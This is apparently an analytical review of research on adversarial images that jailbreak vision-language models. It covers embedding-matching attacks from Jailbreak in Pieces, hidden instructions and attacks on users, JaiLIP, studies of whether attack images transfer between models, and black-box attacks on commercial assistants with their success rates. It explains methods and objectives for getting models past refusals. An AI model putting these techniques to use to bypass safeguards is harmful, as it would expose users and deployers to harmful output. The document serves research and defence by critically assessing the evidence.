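Shayegani and colleagues tested LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open VLM from 2023. They chose eight categories of content that OpenAI's usage rules prohibited, such as harassment and violence. For each category, they made eight altered images and wrote two generic questions. They sent every image-question pair within a category to each model 25 times, for a total of 6,400 queries.

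The images differed in the source of the target embedding. For the bus, the four sources would be the word "bus" passed through CLIP's text encoder, a picture of the written word, a picture of a bus, and a picture of both the bus and the word. Three annotators judged whether each reply was harmful in its category. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.897, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

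| Source of the target embedding | Success rate on LLaVA | Success rate on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, through CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of an object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The text targets serve as a control. Their queries also combined a generic question with an altered image, but they produced almost no harmful replies. So neither the questions nor the strangeness of the images can explain the high rates in the other rows. The difference must come from what the images represented to the model.

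The ranking of the three kinds of picture is less certain. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that combining an object with written words works best, but its lead is only two or three percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 800 replies per figure. Those 800 replies also come from just 32 pairings of an image with a question, so repeating them measures the randomness of the replies more than how well a new image would work.

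Automatic toxicity scores differed more clearly between the types of picture. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, replies scored 33.2 on the Perspective scorer for pictures of written words, 36.3 for pictures of objects and 46.7 for pictures with both, compared with 2.3 for text targets. The annotators had counted nearly as many successes for written words as for the combined pictures, even though the replies to written words were less toxic by this measure. Toxicity is only a rough guide to harm, however, because a polite reply can contain dangerous instructions.

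LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave fewer harmful replies than LLaVA, but Shayegani and colleagues do not consider it safer. It is worse at understanding images, partly because its developers trained it on fewer captions. A model that cannot tell what a picture shows will also miss what an attacker has hidden in it. The attack would therefore become more effective as models get better at understanding images, unless their safety training also improves.

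### The modality gap and the failure of text targets

The word "bus" is a poor target because, although CLIP's training put pictures and captions into one shared space, it only required a picture to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions, so the two need not coincide.

If the toy embedding has a third number that is 1 for every picture and −1 for every text, the picture of the bus is at (1, 1, 1) and the word "bus" is at (1, 1, −1), a distance of 2. The word "dog" is at (1, 0.7, −1), slightly further from the picture, at about 2.02. An encoder like this would still match every picture with its caption, but each picture would be far from all the texts. Shayegani and colleagues call this separation the modality gap, a term they take from Liang and colleagues (2022).

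An image whose embedding exactly matched the word's would need −1 as its third number, and no ordinary picture has that. LLaVA's developers trained its projector and language model on embeddings of real pictures, so the training didn't include images from the text region. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that the model handles such an image as unfamiliar input and doesn't recognise a bus in it.

The researchers compared altered images that matched pictures of a certain subject with a phrase that described the subject accurately. The cosine similarity was between 0.29 and 0.35, where 1 would mean that the embeddings pointed in the same direction. Less accurate phrases on the same theme scored between 0.16 and 0.22. The accurate phrase was therefore closer to the images than the others, but its embedding was still far from theirs.

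The modality gap is a plausible explanation for why text targets failed, but the experiment did not isolate it. CLIP gives a text a single embedding and no patch vectors, so an image prepared to match a text can match it only in the summary embedding, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. The image might fail because its embedding lies outside the region of real pictures, because its patch vectors contain nothing like a bus, or both. A test that started from a text but moved the target embedding into the region of real pictures would help separate these explanations.

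### What an altered image can carry

Shayegani and colleagues checked whether the match held beyond CLIP by asking LLaVA about an altered image. The target was a photograph of a man riding a bicycle through mountains. LLaVA described the altered image as a landscape with a road and a cyclist, and when asked further questions, it said he had a backpack, a helmet, a blue shirt and black trousers. The researchers say the altered image captured almost everything in the target.

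The same conversation is also evidence against the paper's claim that the two images are "semantically identical" to the encoder. LLaVA called the altered image a "colorful, swirly depiction" of the scene, which suggests that some of the visible noise reached the language model along with the cyclist. The questions were also somewhat leading. A VLM asked whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet may say yes because cyclists usually wear one. The conversation is therefore good evidence that the main subject reached the language model, but weaker evidence that the details did.

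Some concepts were easier to hide than others. Words for things that can be photographed, such as "bike" and "pirate", had a strong effect when they appeared in the target picture, while "happy", "talking" and "story" had a weak one. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training data, which is mainly pictures of physical things. For some abstract subjects, splitting the request still got the model to answer when the image was a plain picture of the written phrase, but the disguised version failed because the embedding match did not work.

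The researchers also tried to hide instructions in images. An altered image based on the written words "Speak Pirate" made LLaVA talk like a pirate in 62% of attempts when its choice of words was nearly fixed, and in 12% at the ordinary level of randomness. For LLaMA-Adapter V2, the rates were 8% and zero. Part of the difficulty was that the models had learned to describe text in images and rarely obeyed it, even when it was plainly visible.

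Another test examined attacks on the user, who might take an altered image from a website or an email and then ask for something harmless, such as a message with a shopping list. The attack succeeded if the hidden concept appeared in the reply. With pictures that combined objects and words, the attack succeeded in 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The model carries out the user's harmless request but with the wrong content, so a safeguard that checks only for forbidden requests would miss the attack.

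Papers disagree about how widely a single image can be used. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024) objects that an image containing one concept helps only with requests related to that concept, so an image that represents a bus would not help with a question about trains. Shayegani and colleagues report that the same image worked with questions from several categories, and that a model that had broken its rules once was more likely to do so again, even on another topic. These positions are closer than they sound, because one image of a bus can support many kinds of question about buses, and the model's later replies depend on its earlier ones. Shayegani and colleagues illustrate the effect of earlier replies with examples, so its frequency is hard to judge.

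The 2024 paper avoids the restriction by preparing a general-purpose image that makes the model inclined to agree to any request. Preparing this image requires access to the language model, because the method calculates the probability the model assigns to certain replies. An attacker with access only to the encoder can supply a subject but has no direct way to make the model more compliant.

### How far the success rates reach

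The 87.0% figure depends mainly on the encoder. Shayegani and colleagues prepared the images for each of the two models on a different version of CLIP, chosen to suit that model. LLaVA uses a frozen CLIP, so the attacker's copy of its encoder was exact. The images were unreliable on hosted assistants whose encoders were unknown.

Shayegani and colleagues stressed the danger to closed models with public encoders in their 2023 abstract, but they left closed models out of the abstract published at the ICLR conference in 2024. The later wording fits the evidence better because both models in the main experiment were open.

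Both models also date from 2023, and LLaVA's training with images had not covered refusals. One cannot assume the 87.0% figure holds for a model trained to consider the image and the question together. A newer model might recognize the bus in the altered image and refuse because of it.

The annotators counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful in the context of its category. An appendix adds that the model had to do what the question asked, not merely describe the subject, and that a reply still counted if it ended with a warning. This is stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal. But nobody checked whether the replies were correct or would have helped anyone do harm, and a language model from 2023 could easily produce confidently worded instructions that do not work. The paper is also inconsistent about who judged the replies. The main text describes three volunteers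 who did not see the inputs, while the appendix says that the authors did all the labelling because the material was so unpleasant. If the authors did it, they may have known which images they expected to succeed.

A more important gap is that Shayegani and colleagues report main results only for altered images, though they say the original target images reliably got the models to answer. Without the success rate for the originals, readers cannot tell how much the disguise reduced it. If the originals succeeded 95% of the time, an altered image that succeeded 87% of the time would have kept most of the effect. Either way, much of the result comes from the models answering a split request. The defender of a system like LLaVA would have to fix that first, because blocking altered images would do little good if an ordinary photograph worked too.

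Additional tests give some evidence that the result does not depend on one set of questions. The team rewrote requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, as a generic text plus an image. For one topic, the average success rate was 87.6% on LLaVA and 68.0% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, close to the main results. But the team did the rewriting itself, so these requests are not fully independent of the first set.

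### Attacks with full access to other open models

Researchers with the whole model can calculate gradients through the language model as well as the encoder. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, did this at Florida International University (FIU) with BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, two more open models from 2023. Their method does not match embeddings. It minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\text{mean squared change to the pixels} \;+\; c \cdot L(x')$$

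As in Guan and colleagues' attack, $L(x')$ is small when the model assigns a high probability to a set of prepared harmful sentences. The constant $c$ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept in return. There is no fixed limit on the change to a pixel, but each change must raise the probability of the harmful sentences enough to justify it.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, also had full access, but they altered images to make models answer ordinary questions wrongly. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model from Meta, using 500 examples from VQA v2, a standard collection of photographs with questions and human answers. The attack did not aim for any particular wrong answer, and none of the content was restricted.

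| Study | Model | What the researchers counted | Unaltered image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and Amini | BLIP-2 | Toxic continuations of text snippets | 33.7% | 69.2% |
| Mia and Amini | MiniGPT-4 | Toxic continuations of text snippets | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mia and Amini | BLIP-2 | Rule-breaking replies to 150 transport questions | 30.0% | 75.3% |
| Mia and Amini | MiniGPT-4 | Rule-breaking replies to 150 transport questions | 46.7% | 84.7% |
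| Fox and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Correct answers, colour values changed by up to 8 of 255 steps | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Fox and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision | Correct answers, colour values changed by up to 8 of 255 steps | 42.8% | 33.0% |

JaiLIP clearly made both models' output worse. But the models already produced toxic text about a third of the time with an unaltered image, so the attack had little safety training to overcome. Some of the baseline replies were also not refusals. In the sample Mia and Amini print, the question is how to roll through stop signs without being caught by cameras. With the clean image, BLIP-2 repeated part of the question. With the altered image, it cooperated and gave a list of steps, but one of them was to come to a complete stop, which is what the law requires.

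Mia and Amini had GPT-5 score each transport reply from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a jailbreak. They had prepared the image for this test using 130 examples of the transport-related replies they wanted. The result therefore shows how an attack tailored to one subject can perform on that subject, but it is little evidence of performance on others.

They also compared JaiLIP with a standard gradient attack that limits the change to each colour value. On BLIP-2, the standard attack produced toxic text 64.0% of the time with a limit of 32 steps out of 255, compared with 69.2% for JaiLIP. Doubling the limit to 64 steps lowered the standard attack's rate to 61.5%. A larger limit allows every image that a smaller one allows, so a perfect search could not have done worse. The drop must come from an imperfect search or the randomness of the test, either of which could also explain some of JaiLIP's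 five-point lead.

The claim that the alterations are imperceptible is doubtful. Mia and Amini compared the altered images with the original using SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. JaiLIP's image scored 0.474, between the standard attack's 0.598 at 16 steps and 0.313 at 32. On LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference and is 0 for identical images, JaiLIP's image scored 0.628, much closer to the standard attack at 32 steps (0.660) than at 16 (0.478). Studies of subtle attacks often allow only 4 or 8 steps.

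FIU's press article, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), presents the research more dramatically than the paper does. It compares a doctored panda picture to a skeleton key for a business's AI agent, but the experiments tested two research models from 2023, not a business's agent with filters and access controls. It also describes the pixel changes as microscopic, which the similarity scores do not support. Its statement that JaiLIP nearly doubled the number of harmful responses roughly matches the paper's finding, and its advice to check an AI tool's safeguards before using it is sensible.

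Llama 3.2 Vision is the newest model in this group, and its results are the hardest to interpret. Fox and colleagues conclude that it was more robust than LLaVA because it lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, especially when they allowed large changes. With no effective limit on the change, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 36.0 points and Llama's by 10.2. But Llama answered only 42.8% of the questions correctly before any attack, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full collection. Fox and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to their own set-up, such as how they formatted the questions or processed the images.

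The comparison doesn't establish which model is more robust. A model that already gets most answers wrong has fewer correct answers to lose, and which model lost the larger share of its correct answers depends on the size of the change. At 8 steps, LLaVA lost about a tenth and Llama nearly a quarter. Without a limit, LLaVA lost 41% and Llama 25%. Llama's accuracy also rose and fell irregularly and was higher at 128 steps (37.4%) than at 8 (33.0%), which again suggests an imperfect search or chance.

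It also leaves open whether someone could make Llama 3.2 Vision report a bus in a picture of a dog. Making a model lose accuracy is easier than making it report a chosen concept, and neither amounts to a jailbreak. LLaVA places visual tokens beside the words, whereas Llama 3.2 Vision has extra layers inside the language model that bring in image information. Meta continued to train the image encoder while adding those layers, so an attacker could not use an off-the-shelf copy as with LLaVA. They could take the encoder from Meta's published weights and apply the same objective to it. A direct test would use that encoder to alter an image so that its embedding matches the restricted concept, then compare the model's replies with those to a plain picture of the same concept.

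## Comparative studies of whether attack images work on other models

An attacker without a copy of the target's image encoder can prepare an image on a surrogate and try it on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attack images transfer between VLMs and found that they almost never did. This contrasts with earlier research on other kinds of models. Papernot and colleagues had transferred altered digits to hosted classifiers, and Zou and colleagues (2023) had used open language models to find strings of text that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

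### Tests on more than 40 open models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of open VLMs with different image encoders, language models and training data. The team added 18 of its own with newer language models. All the models follow LLaVA's basic design of an encoder, a projector and a language model, so the team could check whether attack images transferred better between models that shared a component.

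Like Guan and colleagues, they looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests, and they measured progress by the probability the model assigned to replies written in advance. But they had white-box access. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, score whether each reply was both harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims, so nonsense did not count as a success. They also scored replies to the starting image to measure how harmful each model's replies were without an attack.

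The team first prepared images on 30 VLMs, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was prepared on, but none transferred to any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. The results were the same whether the images started as random noise or a photograph, and whichever of three collections of requests the team used. VLMs whose language models had received safety training were jailbroken about as quickly as the others.

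Attackers of classifiers often prepare an example on several models at once, expecting that a change that fools all of them will probably fool another model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this approach on three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it. Preparing an image for eight models also took about as many steps as preparing it for one, which is surprising if the image has to exploit a weakness that all eight share.

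The researchers suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack like Zou and colleagues' chooses about 20 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{100}$ strings. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows nearly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ images. Among so many, one may work on all eight models for eight unrelated reasons, and it would then have no particular effect on a ninth. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the speed of the group attacks and their failure to transfer.

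Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and a method that restricted the search to simpler or more natural changes might have done better.

### How similar the models have to be

The team then looked for cases where transfer would be easier, starting with four VLMs that started training from the same encoder, language model and randomly initialized projector. One was trained on LLaVA's data, and the other three on that data plus more. An attack image made using the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

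Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image prepared on a VLM after one pass through its training data had less and less effect on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the model scored about 40%, not far above its baseline of about 30%. A developer who keeps training a model may therefore disable old attack images without intending to, but an attacker with white-box access could still prepare new ones.

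Schaeffer and colleagues also compared two VLMs that began with identical components and differed only in whether training had one stage or two. In the one-stage model, the projector and language model were trained together from the start. In the two-stage model, the projector was first trained by itself and then together with the language model, as in LLaVA. An image prepared on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. After the first stage, the two-stage model's projector has moved away from its random starting values, but its language model has not changed. The researchers infer that the way visual information enters the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

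Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues took nine closely related VLMs, set one aside as the target and prepared an image on the other eight. This image worked almost as well as one prepared on the target itself, except when the target was the two-stage model, where using eight related models did not help. Strong transfer is therefore possible for an attacker who has many near-copies of the target. An attacker might have these if a company built the target by adapting a public VLM that many others had also adapted, but near-copies of a privately developed model would be hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so nobody can use their result to calculate in advance whether two models are close enough.

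### Chameleon, a model that turns images into tokens

All of these VLMs pass continuous vectors from the encoder to the language model. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied a different design in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*: Chameleon, which Meta trained on images and text together from the start. Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 tokens by matching each part of the image to the nearest token in a fixed vocabulary. This rounding blocks gradients because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the token the same.

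Rando and colleagues avoided the problem with a "tokenizer shortcut", a small network that approximates the rounding with a smooth function. One version predicts the embedding that the language model would receive, and the other predicts a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Using the embedding version on Chameleon-7B, they made a single image that produced harmful replies to 72.5% of 80 new requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack.

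They then tested their images on Chameleon-30B, a larger model of the same family, and on a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Llama 3. For comparison, they tested text strings prepared on Chameleon-7B with GCG, a method from Zou and colleagues that uses gradients to choose tokens.

| Attack prepared on Chameleon-7B | Harmful replies from Chameleon-30B | Harmful replies from LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
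| Image, either shortcut | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text, prepared on 1 request | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| Text, prepared on 10 requests | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Text, prepared on 20 requests | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the images raised the number of harmful replies from seven to eight out of 80, which could easily be chance. Two of the three text strings did much better, but the one prepared on the most requests scored below the baseline. Text attacks can therefore transfer where images do not, though not reliably. The zeros for Chameleon-30B are harder to interpret because the model refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack. Rando and colleagues describe the Chameleon models as overly safe because these models often refuse harmless instructions too.

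Half of the image results are weak evidence about transfer, because the images prepared with the embedding shortcut depend on that shortcut. When Rando and colleagues prepared a separate image for each request, these images succeeded on 70.0% of requests with the shortcut in place and on none when Chameleon-7B processed them normally. An image that fails under normal processing on the model it was prepared for is unlikely to work on another. The other type of image is a fairer test because it still succeeded on 47.5% of requests under normal processing. Its success rate was zero on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6.

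### A proof with two equivalent networks

Neither team could say why attack images should transfer between classifiers, and attack text between language models, but not attack images between VLMs. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that transfer depends on where the attack acts. In their view, a change to the input can carry over because different models respond to inputs in similar ways, but a change to a model's internal representation usually can't because each model represents things in its own way.

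They prove this for a simple case. As a toy example, suppose a network represents a photograph by the numbers (3, 1). To compute a "bus" score, it multiplies them by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results, which gives 3. A second network has the same numbers and weights, but rotated by a quarter turn, so it represents the photograph as (−1, 3), multiplies by (0, 1) and also gets 3. The two networks will give every photograph the same "bus" score, even though their internal numbers differ.

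If an attacker changes the pixels so that the first network's representation becomes (5, 1), its score rises to 5. The second network represents the altered photograph as (−1, 5), so its score also rises to 5. If the attacker instead leaves the photograph unchanged and adds (2, 0) directly to each network's representation, the first network's score again rises to 5, but the second network's representation becomes (1, 3) and its score stays at 3.

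In general, let the first network compute $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input $x$ and $w$ its weights. The second network has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The two rotations cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input, including every altered input:

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

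A change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$, but it shifts the second network's output by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If the attacker can make only a change of limited size, the most effective one for the first network points in the same direction as $w$. The fraction of its effect that survives in the second network is then

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

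where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In the toy example the angle is 90°, so nothing survives. At 60° half the effect would survive, and at 180° the attack would push the second network the wrong way.

In many dimensions, a random rotation almost always leaves the two directions nearly perpendicular, although in two dimensions they might align by chance. The average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. Language models with seven or eight billion parameters typically use 4,096 dimensions, which gives an average of about 0.012. Just over 1% of the effect therefore remains on average, and it is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it. Gupta and colleagues also show that, with 4,096 dimensions, the probability that even a tenth of the effect remains, whether helping or hindering the attack, is below three in a billion.

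The proof does not apply directly to attack images, because images are inputs, and two VLMs that computed exactly the same function of pixels and text would respond identically to every attack image. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for the language model inside a VLM, while visual tokens act more like direct changes to its internal activity, which they compare to a brain implant. The proof does not establish this interpretation. For it to hold, VLMs that treat ordinary photographs alike must respond differently to the strange images an attack produces, and only experiments can show whether they do.

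### Testing the explanation

The researchers began with classifiers, where they could attack both the pixels and the internal representations of the same networks. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting point, all about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. For 20 pictures from one class, they looked for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the one they were prepared on, or slightly worse. Changes to a network's internal representation worked on that network but mostly failed on the rest. Preparing these changes on up to seven networks at once did not help. Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks differ less there.

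For language models, the researchers used "soft prompts", in this case sequences of 80 embeddings placed before a request. These embeddings need not correspond to any words. The researchers prepared soft prompts on eight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and tried each on other models whose embeddings had the same number of dimensions. The prompts rarely had any effect on these other models. However, the attack's success also varied widely between runs on the same model, so some of the failures to transfer come from prompts that were weak even on the original model.

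Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model, which Gupta and colleagues had made by training it further on three different collections of text. This is the strongest part of the evidence because they changed how closely the models' representations matched while keeping the type of attack the same. Cosine similarity, which compares the numbers in two models' representations directly, was above 0.9 for the related versions but below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA, which compares which inputs each model treats as similar and is unaffected by rotation, was above 0.99 for the related versions, but some independent pairs also reached 0.99. A high CKA with a cosine similarity near zero is consistent with two models having the same structure in rotated coordinates. This reading goes a little beyond what Gupta and colleagues say, but it suggests that their simple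 proof describes at least some real pairs of models fairly well.

They then returned to the Prismatic VLMs, using GCG to optimize text strings on two VLMs at a time and testing them on 14 others. Some strings succeeded on every test request for a new model, but a single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across models. Transfer seemed stronger between VLMs with the same family of language model. The image encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the researchers gave the VLMs no images in this test. The results show that the language models inside these VLMs share weaknesses to text, but they don't compare text and image attacks under equal conditions.

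In a more informative test, the researchers fed 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images through the VLMs and compared the representations at several points. Just after the projector, no two VLMs had similar representations, as measured by cosine similarity. By the last layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model had very similar representations. So the projectors represent the same image differently, and the language model makes those representations converge.

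Gupta and colleagues then skipped the encoder and projector and altered the visual tokens directly, using gradients through the language model alone. These attacks did transfer to other VLMs, and the researchers conclude that the projector normally prevents transfer. The attacks probably work only between VLMs that contain the same or closely related language models, because altered visual tokens are much like soft prompts to a language model, and the researchers' soft prompts failed to transfer between independently developed models.

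This test locates the obstacle but does not give an outsider a way around it, because users cannot insert visual tokens after the projector. An attacker would have to upload an image whose pixels produce the right tokens in the target, and which pixels work depends on the target's own encoder and projector.

The conclusion about the projector agrees with the earlier comparison of one-stage and two-stage training, in which training the projector differently was enough to stop attacks from transferring. However, the two results are not fully independent, because Schaeffer worked on both studies and both used Prismatic models, which are small by current standards.

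Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their similarity measures may not predict whether an attack will transfer. They tested only VLMs with a separate encoder and projector. They suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but they did not measure this, and Chameleon lacks the kind of projector they blame for failed transfer. Their explanation is well supported for LLaVA-like models but speculative for models trained on images and text together, which include many of the most capable models.

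### Why matching an embedding is a different attack

These findings seem to conflict with *Jailbreak in Pieces*, in which an image prepared using only CLIP worked on a complete VLM that contained CLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between VLMs that share an encoder.

Schaeffer and colleagues adjusted the image to change the model's final answer and accepted any image that did so, whereas Shayegani and colleagues adjusted it until the encoder's output resembled its output for an ordinary picture. A toy model shows why this difference could matter. Suppose an encoder returns three numbers. The first two describe the subject, and the third is 0 for every normal photograph. Two developers each train a projector for this encoder. Both projectors learn to use the first two numbers correctly. Because the third number is always 0 in training, its weight stays at its random starting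 value, say 2 in one projector and −2 in the other.

An attacker who optimizes an image against the first model's final answer may find that raising the third number in the embedding makes that model more compliant, but the same image would make the second model less compliant. An attacker who copies the embedding of a bus leaves the third number at 0, and both models detect a bus because both projectors learned from pictures of buses. If the two projectors had started with the same random weight for that number, the first attack would also have transferred, which matches the partial transfer between VLMs that began with identical projectors.

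The designs of the attacks suggest that an image that matches an embedding should transfer between VLMs with the same frozen encoder and lose its effect when the encoder changes, while an image optimized against the model's final answer should depend on the particular projector and language model. Neither team tried the other's images. A direct test would be to make an embedding-matching image using CLIP and show it to several Prismatic models, some with CLIP and others with a different encoder.

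The attacks also have different aims. The image of a bus only supplies a subject, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted an image that would override refusals for almost any request. Gupta and colleagues point out that most studies reporting transferable attack images for VLMs set an easier or different task. Some used images with a readable meaning, others counted any toxic output as a success, and others aimed at one particular reply. Gupta and colleagues do not know which difference matters most, but they suspect that an image that overrides refusals so generally depends especially on the details of one model.

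### Whether models are becoming more alike

Attacks could transfer more easily over time if transfer depends on how closely models' representations match. Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that models' internal representations converge as the models grow, an idea they call the "Platonic representation hypothesis". Developers also train their models on much the same data, since most use some approximation of the whole internet. Gupta and colleagues warn that, if this continues, a single attack on representations might eventually work on many models.

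Their own measurements are a reason to treat the prediction cautiously, because the pairs with high CKA and low cosine similarity appear to group pictures in similar ways but use different coordinates. Convergence of that kind would not help an attacker who adds the same numbers to both models' representations. It might help one who alters pixels to match an embedding, because that attack only needs both encoders to place the altered image near pictures of buses, whatever coordinates each uses. But two encoders that group ordinary photographs in similar ways may still place an image designed to mislead one of them near different pictures. Testing the prediction would require repeating the transfer experiments on larger and newer models.

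### How evaluation choices can inflate transfer

Niu and colleagues (2024) reported that images prepared on MiniGPT-4 did transfer to four other open VLMs. They used AdvBench, one of the collections Schaeffer and colleagues used. Schaeffer and colleagues think the disagreement may come from the scoring. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, so nonsense could count. They also accepted replies that partly described the picture, and such replies were more likely because they started from harmful pictures, such as a grenade.

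The paper also reports no success rates without an attack. Its success rate for LLaVA was around 25%, about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no adversarial image. When they gave LLaVA the request from the paper's main example of transfer, without any image, it produced almost the same harmful article. Many of the differences between the paper's results were around five percentage points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of ten points from random variation alone. Schaeffer and colleagues had a contrary result to defend and offer these points as conjectures, but the missing baseline is a serious gap regardless.

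Research on classifiers has similar problems despite its longer history. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and reran them under the same conditions. For most of the tests, they altered 1,000 photographs using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, then tried them on seven other classifiers and five defences. Several newer methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, which had an average success rate of 52.7%. Two of them, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out strong earlier methods or compared their attack with a weaker type of attack.

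Wang and colleagues also list less visible choices that affect the results. Some researchers test altered images without the rounding needed to save them as image files. Some attack older public versions of a classifier, which are less robust than the current ones. Others get better results by computing many more gradients per image and do not report the extra computation. The paper does not estimate how much each choice raises the success rates, but the first two would usually favour the attacker.

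Their averages overstate how well attacks work on other models, because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The basic method MI-FGSM averages 38.3% with ResNet-50 and about 33% without it. Against one classifier that its developers had trained to resist attacks, the 27 or so gradient-based methods all scored between 39.7% and 49.7%, whether they were weak or strong elsewhere. This is probably because the classifier mislabels more than a third of the photographs even without an attack, and the success rate counts those errors.

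The attacker's goal has a much larger effect. When any wrong label counted as a success, the BSR method had an average success rate of 74.0%. When the classifier had to give one chosen wrong label, BSR still succeeded every time on ResNet-50, but its average fell to 23.6%. On a vision transformer, its success rate fell from 54.3% to 4.4%. A jailbreak resembles the harder task, since the attacker needs a particular kind of reply and not just a mistake. This difference in goals may partly explain why transfer is common between classifiers and rare between VLMs. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues transferred chosen labels between their ten classifiers, although those networks had the same design and training data.

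## Tests against commercial models

Schaeffer and colleagues found that images meant to override a model's refusals almost never transferred between the open VLMs they tested. Other researchers report that altered images succeed more than 90% of the time on closed products such as GPT-4o, but most of them tested whether the model would describe the picture wrongly rather than whether it would drop its refusals.

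### From Bard to GPT-4o

In an early test, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong and colleagues (2023) used public models to alter photographs from a collection made for a 2017 competition on adversarial examples. Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, described 22% of the altered photographs wrongly. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hu and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini give interpretations the attacker had chosen, such as describing hazardous content as safe.

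Most later papers build on M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li, Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). The method takes two unrelated pictures, such as a dog and a bus, and alters the dog picture until several public encoders represent it much as they represent the bus picture. *Jailbreak in Pieces* also matches embeddings, but M-Attack does so without the target's encoder and compares regions of the pictures instead of whole pictures.

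The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In a comparison of different groups of surrogate models, attacks using one group succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% on Google's Gemini 2.0, but only 17% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

An attack counts as a success if a language model, scoring how closely the reply resembles the target picture from 0 to 1, gives it more than 0.3. A second measure uses a few keywords that people wrote for each target picture and records how often replies match at least a quarter, at least half, or all of them. If the keywords were "bus", "driving" and "bridge", the reply "a bus parked in a field" would meet only the lowest threshold.

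### Results on models from September 2026

Largely the same group published an improved version, M-Attack-V2, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). To test it on six commercial models that were current in September 2026, they randomly paired 100 photographs from the competition collection with 100 target pictures. They let each colour value change by up to 16 of 255 steps and sent the altered photographs to the models through the companies' developer interfaces. They also ran the older methods on the same pairs.

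| Model | Method from the Bard study | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12% | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 24% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 95% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 88% | 95% | 35% |

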